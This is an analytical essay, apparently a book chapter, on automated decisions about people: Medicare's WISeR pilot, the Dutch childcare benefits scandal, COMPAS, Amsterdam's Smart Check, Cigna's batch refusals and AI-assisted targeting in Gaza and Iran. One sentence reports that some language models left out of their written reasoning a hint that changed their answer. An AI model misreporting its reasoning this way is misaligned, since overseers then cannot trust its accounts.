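Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, had rarely required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, began a six-year trial of advance approval in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The trial, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), covers 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis and, in some of the states, skin substitutes for wounds. In each state, one technology company reviews the requests with the help of AI. Doctors can treat patients without requesting approval, but the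 company then reviews the bill before Medicare pays it.

CMS has a good reason to look at these services. Medicare's average spending each time a patient received a skin substitute rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to the health-policy organisation KFF, as reported in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. Unnecessary operations also hurt patients, as CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* points out, so a correct refusal can protect the patient as well as save money. WISeR excludes emergencies, and the companies should normally answer within three days.

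The way CMS pays the companies is harder to defend. They earn nothing for an approval. For a refused request that stays refused, CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets the payment at

0.25 × *b* × (1 − *d*) × *q*,

where *b* is what Medicare typically spends when a patient in the area gets the service, *d* is the share of such claims that Medicare was already refusing in 2025, and *q* is a quality score. If *b* is $2,000 and *d* is 10 per cent, a company with a top score earns $450 for each refusal. The lowest possible *q* is 0.9, so the worst-rated company still earns $405.

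CMS answers that the companies have many reasons to be careful. It audits their decisions and can expel an inaccurate company. The companies must also process unlimited repeat requests at their own expense, and they lose the payment if the doctor gets the service approved within 120 days or wins an appeal. These last two rules discourage refusals that somebody is likely to challenge, but a wrong refusal that nobody challenges still earns the company the same $450 as a correct one unless an audit catches it.

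A clinician must review every refusal, and the doctor who made the request can ask to discuss it with a clinician. But a formal appeal is possible only after the patient has had the treatment and Medicare has refused to pay for it. Before the treatment, the doctor must tell the patient in writing that Medicare is not expected to cover it. Patients who can't risk having to pay may therefore never get the chance to appeal.

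Early results show that WISeR reduces treatment. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reported that Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0 per cent and the other services by 19.5 per cent. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reported no significant change in services that still needed no approval, which suggests that WISeR caused the drop. But Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care had been wasteful or necessary, so it is still unclear whether the trial is working.

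The trial has also been slow for some people. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that criticises the programme, sued for CMS's internal records, which describe one request that went unanswered for 83 days. Two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, though a high refusal rate may be right for services that doctors often misuse. In CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*, Oklahoma rancher Bill Curry describes spending ten hours on the road for one injection because he learned only when he arrived that he needed approval, and none of that time appears in Medicare's accounts.

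### Counting the people who never appeal

Compared with the process it replaced, an automated system has a yearly value of roughly

net benefit = *N* × *s* − *D* × *L* − *W* × *M* − *P* × *c*.

*N* is the number of decisions a year, and *s* is the processing cost that software saves on each. *D* is the number of extra wrongful denials, and *L* is the average loss to a person wrongly denied. *W* is the number of extra wrongful approvals, and *M* is their average cost. *P* is the number of extra appeals, and *c* is what each costs both sides. *D*, *W* and *P* can be negative if the software does better than the staff did.

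An office's own accounts treat a wrongful denial as a saving, because the office keeps the money. The formula counts it as a loss, because the money belonged to someone else. (An economist might call it a transfer and count only the further harm, but by the same logic most of the cost of wrongful approvals would disappear too.)

Suppose an office makes 100,000 decisions a year and software saves €30 on each. The software also prevents 500 wrongful approvals worth €1,000 each. However, it wrongly refuses 2,000 people whom the staff would have approved, and each of them stands to lose €2,000. Five per cent of them appeal, and every appeal succeeds, but each one costs €1,000 and involves a delay that does €500 of harm.

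| € million a year | Counting only those who appeal | Counting everyone |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cheaper processing | +3.00 | +3.00 |
| Fewer wrongful approvals | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Cost of 100 appeals | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Delay for those who appeal | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Loss to the 1,900 who never appeal | not counted | −3.80 |
| Net benefit | +3.35 | −0.45 |

The office sees a gain of more than €3 million and only 100 mistakes, all corrected. Including the losses of people who never appealed turns that gain into a loss, even though the software wrongly refused only 2 per cent of applicants. If all 2,000 people wrongly refused had appealed, the appeals and delays would have cost €3 million, leaving a net benefit of €0.5 million. An office that makes appeals difficult may therefore save itself money but leave society as a whole worse off.

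The invented 5 per cent is not pessimistic. In a letter to CMS about WISeR, 31 House Democrats cited a 2018 report by the health department's inspector general on Medicare Advantage. As Becker's' *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot* noted, it found that 75 per cent of denials were overturned on appeal. The same report found that patients and doctors had appealed only about 1 per cent of denials. A better estimate of the hidden errors came in 2022, when the inspector general had a random sample of refused advance requests re-examined and found that 13 per cent had met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below 75 per cent, as one would expect if the strongest cases get appealed, but it is still about one refusal in eight. (Neither report was specifically about software.)

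Sampling refusals in this way is the only reliable way to find *D*, and an office can do it cheaply. Published figures are not much help because American insurers, which have had to publish approval and denial rates since March 2026, need only do so for all medical services combined, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*. In a June 2026 letter, the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) asked CMS for WISeR's waiting times, refusals and appeal rates in each state, which would fill in part of the formula.

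Even if the total is positive, fairness is still a problem, because the person who loses €2,000 is rarely the one who gains from cheaper processing. An office could address this by using some of the savings to find and pay the people it wrongly refused. If the savings can't cover this, they weren't large enough to justify the system.

### Automating only the approvals

An office could let software approve claims automatically but require a person to decide every refusal. CMS wants WISeR to approve requests automatically wherever possible. Reuben Steiger argues in The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No* that a machine can recommend but should never decide, which would rule out even automatic approvals. But banning them would give up the most attractive part of automation, since a person who gets what she asked for on the first day rarely needs to question the decision.

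If the software in the example above approved 80,000 claims and staff decided the other 20,000, the saving on processing would fall from €3 million to €2.4 million. A wrongful refusal costs €1,975 on average, so staff would make up the difference if they prevented about 304 of the 2,000 wrongful refusals.

Figures from Texas suggest that savings of time and money might justify the delegation. About 62 per cent of WISeR requests there got initial approval, and this rose to 84 per cent after physicians reviewed the rest, according to Washington Post data in Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Physicians therefore approved about 22 of every 38 requests that failed at first.

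One weakness of the design is that the reviewer may just sign whatever the software has flagged. Doctors at the insurer Cigna reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal. Another is that requests the software doesn't approve have to wait for a person, and for a patient in pain, a long wait is much like a refusal. If an office cuts its staff because software handles the easy claims, the difficult ones could wait longer than before.

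It is also easy to refuse people without calling it a refusal. WISeR companies can "dismiss" a request, for example because a billing number is missing, and nobody then considers whether the patient needs the treatment. An office can also approve less than a person asked for. The Arkansas home-care software gave people some hours of care, but too few. To protect people, the rule has to cover every outcome that leaves them with less than they requested or already had.

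Wrongful approvals also cost money, and people will learn what to write to get one. EFF found that a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company responsible for Ohio, told CMS that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request until the software was. This protected patients from wrongful refusals, but it also meant paying for a review that refused no requests.

The design works best where approving one person does little harm to others. It doesn't work when ten people apply for one council flat, because approving one means refusing nine. It also wouldn't be safe for bail, where a mistaken release can get someone else hurt.

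### Should offices be predicting at all?

Angelina Wang and colleagues object to a whole class of these systems in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). By predictive optimization they mean using machine learning to predict a person's future and making a decision about that person on the basis of the prediction. COMPAS does this, while a rule that stops payments above an earnings limit does not. Wang and her co-authors reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and picked eight important systems to examine closely. They argue that such systems fail on their own terms, because the same objections undermine the developers' claims of accuracy, efficiency and fairness in all eight:

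- An accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision. Someone likely to miss court may need a reminder or a bus fare more than a cell.
- The model often predicts something other than what the office cares about, such as arrests instead of crimes.
- The people it learned from may differ from the people it judges.
- Nobody can predict individual lives very accurately, with or without machine learning.
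- Accuracy differs between groups, and adjusting the model can't fully fix that.
- Giving people a proper chance to contest decisions uses up the time and money that the system was supposed to save.
- People change their behaviour to suit the model, which makes it less accurate.

They conclude that developers should have to show that a system is not harmful before anyone uses it, and that critics should not have to prove the harm.

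The sixth objection challenges the core of the efficiency argument, but it is only partly right. Appeals do reduce what the office saves, but in the worked example they cost less than leaving people wrongly refused, so the system did better when everyone appealed. The objection is strongest against an office whose savings depend on people not appealing.

The best reply to the paper as a whole is that somebody often has to predict anyway. New York's judges had to estimate who would miss court, and most of the objections apply to them too, since they also learn from past cases that may not resemble the next one. In Kleinberg's data, they released nearly half of the 1 per cent of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and more than half of those released then missed court. Without the model, the decision would rest on the judge's guess, which may be worse and is no easier to contest.

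This reply is fairly convincing for bail, at least as a reason to test a model in real courtrooms. It is more convincing for mammograms, where later tests show who had cancer. It is much weaker for nursing care, because a doctor can examine the patient and judge what she needs now, so an insurer has less reason to rely on how long other people stayed. The reply doesn't help Marta's office, which only had to find out whether the earnings were hers and had no need to predict anything.

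## Are automated decisions more neutral than human ones?

Marta's caseworker might dislike her accent or lose patience on a Friday afternoon. Software has neither problem, so people also defend automated decisions as more neutral than human ones. "Neutral" can mean at least three things here:

- Everyone faces the same rule.
- Nobody decides out of a personal motive, such as a grudge or a bribe.
- The decision rests on facts alone, without any value judgement.

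Fixed-rule software is good at applying the same rule to everyone. It compares Ines's earnings with the €600 limit in the same way every month, whoever is on duty. This consistency also helps agency, because inconsistent decisions make it hard for people to plan their lives. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* takes this point from the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman. Other kinds of software are less consistent. A model that keeps learning may score the same application differently in March and in June. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may give two different recommendations on the same file.

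Software has no personal motives, but it can copy the prejudices in the human judgements it learned from. In Rotterdam, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, an algorithm ranked welfare recipients based on their clothing and their fluency in Dutch. A program that scores files can't see clothing, so an official presumably judged it and recorded that judgement in the file.

Software cannot make decisions about people without value judgements. Suppose Marta's office buys a model to find fraudulent claims. It could have bought one to find people it was underpaying, so somebody has already decided which mistakes matter. Nobody can measure fraud directly, so the model has to learn from a proxy, such as the office's past fraud findings. Such findings can be wrong, as tens of thousands were in Michigan.

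The data also depend on whose claims the office chose to check. Suppose immigrants and other people each make 1,000 claims, and one in ten claims from each group contains an error. If officials check 150 claims from immigrants and 50 from other people, they will find about 15 errors among the immigrants' claims and 5 among the others. A model that treats every unchecked claim as correct would then estimate an error rate three times as high for immigrants.

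Finally, somebody has to choose how high a score must be before the office stops a payment. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is fraudulent, *g* the benefit of stopping a fraudulent claim and *c* the harm of stopping an honest one. Stopping the payment does more good than harm, on average, when

*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, which means *p* > *c* ÷ (*c* + *g*).

If *g* is €2,000 and the office counts only €500 of staff time as *c*, the threshold is 20 per cent. If it also counts the risk of losing a home and sets *c* at €8,000, the threshold is 80 per cent. A claimant with a score of 50 per cent loses her payment under the first threshold and keeps it under the second, although the model is the same. Choosing *c* is a value judgement, even if it looks technical, and that appearance can be politically useful.

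### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Since 2005, the Dutch tax authority has run a benefit that helps parents pay for childcare. In 2013 it began using a risk classification model to predict which applications were likely to contain errors. According to the Dutch data protection regulator's penalty decision, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021), the model used dozens of indicators, such as how many children an applicant had, and adjusted itself as it learned. It selected applications for officials to check by hand but didn't decide who was entitled to the benefit, which depended on the law.

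From at least March 2016 until October 2018, one of the indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. Combined with other indicators, not being Dutch made a check more likely. The tax authority had added this indicator because of what its earlier checks had found, but such findings can mislead if officials didn't choose those checks at random. The finance minister later admitted that the authority had not properly justified the indicator.

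This model counted a woman with both Dutch and Moroccan nationality as Dutch. Her second nationality could still matter outside the model, because officials investigating organised fraud usually asked for applicants' nationalities, including second ones. The regulator said the authority should have deleted its records of second nationalities in January 2014, but its systems still held them for 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to the Dutch technology magazine Computable.

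A high score could lead to years of trouble. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the authority suspended the benefits of parents the model had selected, although its officials couldn't see what had produced the score. The authority asked these parents for more evidence but often wouldn't tell them what was missing or wrong. If the childcare contract lacked a signature, or a parent hadn't paid her full share of the costs, the authority could demand a large sum back immediately.

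The sums were so large because the authority treated entitlement as all or nothing, and the country's highest administrative court accepted this until October 2019. For example, a parent who received €10,000 in benefit but paid the nursery only €1,900 of her own €2,000 share could have to repay the full €10,000. According to Amnesty, the authority had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself, so it had a motive to recover money whether or not the accusation was right.

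IamExpat's *Over 4.000 childcare benefit scandal victims still await Dutch aid* reports that 26,000 families were falsely accused between 2005 and 2019. Many lost their homes or jobs. The scandal became public in 2018, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

### How much of this did the model do?

The false accusations began years before the model existed, and some later ones did not involve it. In 2017, the Dutch National Ombudsman reported on 232 families whose benefits the tax authority had stopped because it suspected their childminding agency of fraud. Officials had singled out the agency and then treated its customers as suspects. Amnesty calls the model a small but important part of the scandal.

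Imagine that the authority had kept the model but dropped the all-or-nothing rule. Foreign parents would still have faced more checks, which is discrimination, but a parent with a missing signature could have signed the form and moved on. Now imagine that it had kept the rule but chosen applications at random. It could still have ruined many families, but being a foreigner would not have made this more likely. So the model helps explain who suffered, while the law, as officials and judges applied it, explains most of how badly. (The model may also have increased the number of victims, if it was better than chance at finding small errors.)

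The regulator's findings concern only the use of data. It fined the finance minister €2.75 million for keeping records of second nationalities, using nationality in the risk model and using it to look for organised fraud. It found all three practices unlawful and the last two also discriminatory. Amnesty goes further and calls the model racial profiling. Neither finding depends on the repayment rules, so a tax authority with a lawful model could still have demanded repayment of €10,000 over €100.

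### Compensation in 2026

The government at first expected a few thousand victims. 69,000 people applied, and it recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). By February 2026 it had assessed all of their cases and paid each parent at least €30,000, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026). The average payment was just over €40,000. About 19,000 parents had also claimed for further losses, such as a home or a job, but only 3,300 of them had received compensation for those losses by March.

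One committee had a queue of about 9,000 parents and would have needed another 15 years to help them all, so the government asked the parents to choose a faster route. Most have chosen a foundation that hears each family's story in person. The foundation settles about 300 claims a month but would need to settle 675 a month to finish by the end of 2027, according to Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026).

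Some of the compensation may have gone to parents who weren't victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, based on seven unnamed sources and internal documents. The government had recognised many parents as victims because it believed the tax authority had stopped their benefit without sending a letter that gave them a chance to respond. Records show that many did get such letters, but officials didn't use the records because they were afraid of treating parents unfairly again. The ministry has not explicitly denied the findings and says it can't give a number without reassessing every file. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that the government won't ask for the money back and that the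 mistaken payments delayed help for real victims.

For some families, €30,000 was far too little. In *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*, the opinionated news site De Dagelijkse Standaard describes a mother from whom the authority reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000, only part of it rightly. It deducted the debts from her housing and healthcare benefits and seized part of her wages until 2022. She said she had lost her home twice, and the state did not dispute this. The state eventually paid her €197,092, and a court in The Hague ruled that it must also compensate her three children, because officials should have foreseen what the debts would do to them.

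### COMPAS and the meaning of a fair score

Removing nationality from the model, as the Dutch tax authority did in 2018, may not be enough to prevent bias. COMPAS, the risk-assessment tool from the Loomis case, doesn't use race as an input, but it is the subject of the best-known dispute about racial bias in software.

Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica started the dispute with *Machine Bias* (2016). They compared the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether those defendants were arrested again within two years. Among people who were not arrested again, 45 per cent of black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. Among people who were arrested again, 48 per cent of white defendants had received a low score, compared with 28 per cent of black defendants.

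Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that a score meant much the same for everyone. Among those with a medium or high score, 63 per cent of black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants were arrested again. Statisticians call scores calibrated across groups if people with the same score reoffend equally often, regardless of group.

Both sides had their figures right. The base rates were different, because 51 per cent of the black defendants and 39 per cent of the white ones had a new arrest. In 2016 and 2017, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues and, separately, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved that when base rates differ, no imperfect score can be calibrated and also have equal error rates. Here is an invented example with 1,000 people in each group:

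| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| People with a new arrest | 500 | 300 |
| Rated high risk | 750 | 250 |
| New arrests among those rated high | 450 (60%) | 150 (60%) |
| Rated low risk | 250 | 750 |
| New arrests among those rated low | 50 (20%) | 150 (20%) |
| False alarms among people with no new arrest | 300 of 500 (60%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
| Misses among people with a new arrest | 50 of 500 (10%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

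A high rating means a 60 per cent chance of a new arrest in both groups, and a low rating means 20 per cent, so the scores are calibrated. But someone in group A who stays out of trouble is four times as likely to have received a high rating. Chouldechova's formula shows why:

*f* = *b* ÷ (1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*) ÷ *v* × (1 − *m*),

where *f* is the false alarm rate, *b* the base rate, *v* the share of people rated high who have a new arrest, and *m* the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool missed. If *v* and *m* are the same in both groups but *b* is not, *f* must differ, unless the tool raises no false alarms at all or catches nobody.

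The developers could equalise the error rates instead. If the tool had a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent and a miss rate of 30 per cent in both groups, a high rating would mean a 78 per cent chance of a new arrest in group A but only 60 per cent in group B. A judge who treated the two ratings alike would be jailing people in group B on weaker evidence. Someone has to decide which kind of unfairness is worse, and they can't do that by calculation alone.

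The base rates may not be neutral, because they count arrests rather than crimes. If the police watch black neighbourhoods more closely, more residents there will be arrested for the same behaviour, and a perfectly calibrated score will reproduce that difference in court.

Replacing the software with human judgment would not eliminate the racial disparity in errors. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked people recruited online to predict whether Broward County defendants would reoffend, using short descriptions that did not mention race. The participants were about as accurate as COMPAS and, like COMPAS, wrongly predicted reoffending more often for black defendants than for white defendants.

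### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam spent about five years and hundreds of thousands of euros trying to build a fair model for picking out welfare applications to investigate further. According to Lighthouse Reports, which investigated the project with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, the city hired consultants, talked to academics and chose an algorithm that people could understand over more opaque ones. The city also consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the idea.

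The model, called Smart Check, learned from past cases and used 15 pieces of data about each application. When early tests showed ethnic bias, the city reweighted the training data, which means changing how much each past case counts. Suppose officials had found problems with 30 out of 100 immigrant applicants and 20 out of 100 others. If each of the 30 counts as five-sixths of a case and each of the 20 as one and a quarter, both totals come to 25. Once the remaining cases are reweighted to match, the model no longer learns that immigrants are riskier.

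Before piloting Smart Check, the City of Amsterdam wrote in its public register of algorithms that the system treated groups more equally than its staff did on almost all sensitive characteristics, and was better at choosing which applications to investigate. The pilot, on real applications, supported neither claim. Smart Check was no more effective than the caseworkers, and some biases remained, including one against women, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of the reporting. MIT Technology Review (2025) also concluded that the system was neither fair nor effective in the pilot. The city dropped the project in autumn 2024, amid growing political pressure.

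One likely reason is that reweighting corrects only the biases somebody has looked for, and only in past cases, while the next applicants may be different. This single pilot shows that good results on old data are not enough to establish that a model is fair, though it doesn't prove that a fair model is impossible. Unlike Michigan and Arkansas, Amsterdam at least found the problems with its system before relying on it.

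The journalists could check the results only because the city helped. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' scores, so the journalists sent their code to city officials, who ran it on the real data and sent back the totals. The Dutch tax authority gave outsiders no such opportunity. Even if the pilot had succeeded, an applicant could not have learned from equal error rates why the city was investigating her. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* warns that organisations can often equalise results between groups fairly easily while ignoring whether they should use the system at all.

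### Is it a double standard?

Human decisions are often far from neutral. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that Colombians seeking asylum in Miami had a 5 per cent chance of success with one judge and an 88 per cent chance with another in the same building. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent invented job applications to American employers and reported in 2004 that applications with typically white names got about 50 per cent more replies than identical ones with typically black names.

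People are also bad at knowing their own reasons. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly preferred the pair on the far right. Nobody gave the position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, almost everyone denied it. Some language models similarly left out of their written reasoning a hint that had changed their answer.

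In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues use evidence of this kind to argue that critics hold software to an unrealistically high standard. A judge explains a sentence by saying what she believed and what she was trying to achieve, and no one expects her to describe what her neurons were doing. They think software should have to provide explanations at the same level, and that regulators who insist on seeing its inner workings may be asking for more than is useful. If they are right, a demanding rule could keep software from being used and leave asylum seekers with the judge who accepts 5 per cent of claims.

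The law professor Katherine Strandburg, quoted in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, answers part of this by arguing that institutions require reasons "precisely because human decision makers are inscrutable", not because they expect an accurate report of what went on in anyone's head. A caseworker's written reasons might be a rationalisation, but an appeal body can still compare them with the file, and Marta can point out if they name the wrong earnings. Treating software the same way as people therefore means requiring reasons that somebody can check and use to reverse the decision, and Marta's one-line letter contained none.

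Zerilli's objection therefore applies to a demand to explain every weight in a model, but not to the narrower right to know the rule and the facts behind a decision. Good offices already required their staff to give both. If an office never gave reasons before, its staff should have to give them too.

Software can be easier to check for discrimination than a person is. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Kleinberg and colleagues point out that investigators can examine the data a model learned from and test how its output changes when they change an input, whereas they can't rerun an employer's decision with a different name on the application. But this helps only if the organization using the model keeps the records and lets somebody run the tests.

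### One arbitrary rule for everyone

*The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2021) gives a different reason to worry more about software. It distinguishes arbitrary decisions that are inconsistent, like the asylum decisions in Miami, from those that are consistent but have no good basis, as when a coach always picks runners by the colour of their shoes. Automation reduces inconsistency, but it can apply a baseless rule to everyone.

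"The Algorithmic Leviathan" argues that a single arbitrary decision doesn't necessarily wrong the person it excludes, but that a moral problem arises when many institutions use the same system, because it can exclude the same people from a whole field of opportunities. Suppose ten employers each reject 20 per cent of qualified applicants for no good reason. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject a particular applicant is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they all use the same software, the chance is one in five. The number of unjustified rejections is the same in both cases, but with shared software the same applicants are rejected by all ten employers. Kyle Behm's string of rejections after personality tests may have been a case of this.

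The argument is strongest where many decision-makers used to act independently, as in hiring and lending. It applies less to a benefit office, which already had a monopoly and a single set of rules. Even there, a claimant could sometimes call back and reach a more careful official, but this depended on luck, and people without the time or confidence to try again missed out.

Uniformity can also help, because correcting a shared rule corrects it for everyone at once. No single ruling could have corrected the decisions of all the judges in Miami. When the Australian government finally gave up income averaging, it stopped creating false debts that way for the whole country.

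## Does a human reviewer restore control?

Marta's office could answer many of these objections by promising that an official will check each suspension before it takes effect. On day 1 the official would open Marta's file, see that the earnings belonged to somebody else and continue the payment. Marta would keep her flat and might never learn of the mistake.

To do this, the official needs:

- time to look at the file;
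- information that doesn't come from the software, such as a payroll record or a phone call to Marta;
- enough training to recognise a mistake;
- the authority to overrule the software;
- an employer that doesn't penalise her for using it.

A reviewer who has only four of these may still not restore control. An official who has an hour for each case but can read only the software's one-line output would also approve Marta's suspension. An official who needs a manager's signature to keep a payment going, but can stop one with a click, will soon lean toward stopping payments because it is easier.

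Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, calls a system quasi-automated if a person formally decides but in practice just approves what the machine recommends. His seven criteria for identifying such systems overlap with the list above. He asks how much time the person has, how qualified she is, what information she can see, and whether she can change the decision and regularly does so. He also asks how much support she gets with stressful work, whether she has to adapt to the system instead of the system serving her, and how much legal liability she carries. Heavy liability is a warning sign because the company may have put her there mainly to take the blame.

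A human reviewer's control is a matter of degree, and Wagner gives no cut-off. One of his examples is the European border guard, who has an average of 12 seconds to judge a traveller, by the EU border agency's estimate. He doubts that guards would ignore a computer's tip about a traveller. Legal safeguards for solely automated decisions may not apply once a person is involved, so an office has a reason to exaggerate what its reviewers do.

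The criterion about disagreement can make a good reviewer look like a rubber stamp. If the software is wrong once in 100 cases, a perfect reviewer will disagree with it only once in 100 cases. A better test is to slip in cases that the office knows to be wrong, much as airports add fake images of weapons to baggage scans. If officials approve 45 out of 50 planted files that contain another person's earnings, their approval is weak evidence that a decision is correct.

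### Minutes per case

The time available for review is

minutes per case = (reviewers × hours × 60) ÷ cases.

If four officials each work seven hours a day and the software proposes 120 suspensions daily, they have 14 minutes for each, enough to open a file and make a phone call. If it proposes 1,200, they have 84 seconds. The extra proposals cost the office almost nothing, but keeping the 14 minutes would mean hiring 36 more officials.

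*Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* (Clyde, 2021) argues that proper review is self-defeating, because an office with enough staff to review every decision faithfully could have had those staff make the decisions in the first place. But an office doesn't have to spend the same time on every case. In the Swedish mammogram trial, software sent the riskiest scans to a second radiologist. If an automatic payroll search cleared 900 of the 1,200 proposed suspensions, Marta's officials would have more than five minutes for each of the other 300.

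Besides time, a reviewer needs the reasons behind a score. *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023) argues that without them, nobody can tell how much weight to give the score. Suppose Marta's fraud score is high because she recently moved house. An official who doesn't know why the score is high might see the move in her file and count it against her a second time. The chapter concludes that supervision can't make up for a tool that was unfit to begin with.

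### Cigna's signatures

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how the American insurer Cigna refused claims for cheap tests and treatments. Its system, PxDx, checks each bill against a list of the illnesses for which Cigna will pay for the procedure. If the patient's illness isn't on the list, the claim goes to one of Cigna's doctors, who signs refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a ..."

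According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022. At the reported average of 1.2 seconds per claim, the whole company spent about 100 hours reviewing them. One doctor refused 121,000 of them. Spending five minutes on each of that doctor's claims would have taken about 10,000 hours, or two months' work for about 30 doctors. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many cases they had cleared.

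The savings depended on speed. Alan Muney, the doctor who led the system's development, said Cigna used to pay many small bills because a proper review cost more than the bill. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save US$2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. Former executives said that processing a refusal in the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars, so reading the files would have eliminated the savings.

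Muney argues that Cigna was entitled to refuse these claims and that everyone benefits when insurers don't pay for unnecessary care. A mismatch between test and illness may well justify many of the refusals. But Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had to appeal twice over a $350 blood test that had correctly shown a lack of vitamin D. Cigna's second reviewer upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, even though the test was meant to find out whether he had one. An outside doctor overturned the refusal seven months after the test. Cigna had estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal.

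Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said that PxDx speeds up payment and that, because the review comes after treatment, nobody goes without care. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

The plaintiffs in that lawsuit say their insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director. Cigna replied that its medical directors do decide. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), the judge rejected the idea that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", though at that stage he had to assume the plaintiffs' account was true. He also found that three of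 the six plaintiffs' claims had never gone through PxDx. According to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), lawyers were still questioning witnesses in August 2026, and the trial was set for 30 November 2027.

### Twenty seconds per target

Reviewers in Gaza may have had more time per case, but they reportedly made just as little difference. +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024) relies on accounts from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that began in October 2023. They said a program called Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how closely their data resembled those of known militants. At its peak, it marked 37,000 people as suspected members of armed groups.

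The officers said staff had checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found about 90 per cent of them right. After that, the army let officers act on its lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. One senior officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. At that speed, one person could get through all 37,000 people on the list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If one in ten was wrong, the list included about 3,700 people who did not belong on it.

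The officers said they spent the 20 seconds checking that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. This would catch the mistake if a militant had given his phone to his sister, but would miss phones passed to a son, a brother or another man, which the senior officer said were a common source of error. Even an hour of such checks would have missed these errors, because confirming that the target is a man doesn't show that he is the militant.

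He also defended the system. He said that everyone there had lost people in the Hamas attack, and that he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious point about human bias, but it supports using the software rather than the human review. He said he had "zero added value as a human" except as a stamp of approval.

The Israeli army denies much of this. In a statement published by The Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), it calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, denies using artificial intelligence to identify terrorists, and says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. RUSI, a British defence think tank, notes in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that nobody can fully verify the reports without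 access to the army's systems, though it thinks the evidence points to speed more than accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) later found that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

The army and the officers flatly disagree about what Lavender is. Their accounts of human review may both be partly right, because the army is describing its rules and the officers are describing what they did. An officer told to examine each target independently still needs the time and the intelligence files to do it.

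### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. It killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12, according to the UN and Iranian officials cited in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). Palantir's Maven Smart System helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. It combines intelligence from many sources and uses the language model Claude to help rank targets.

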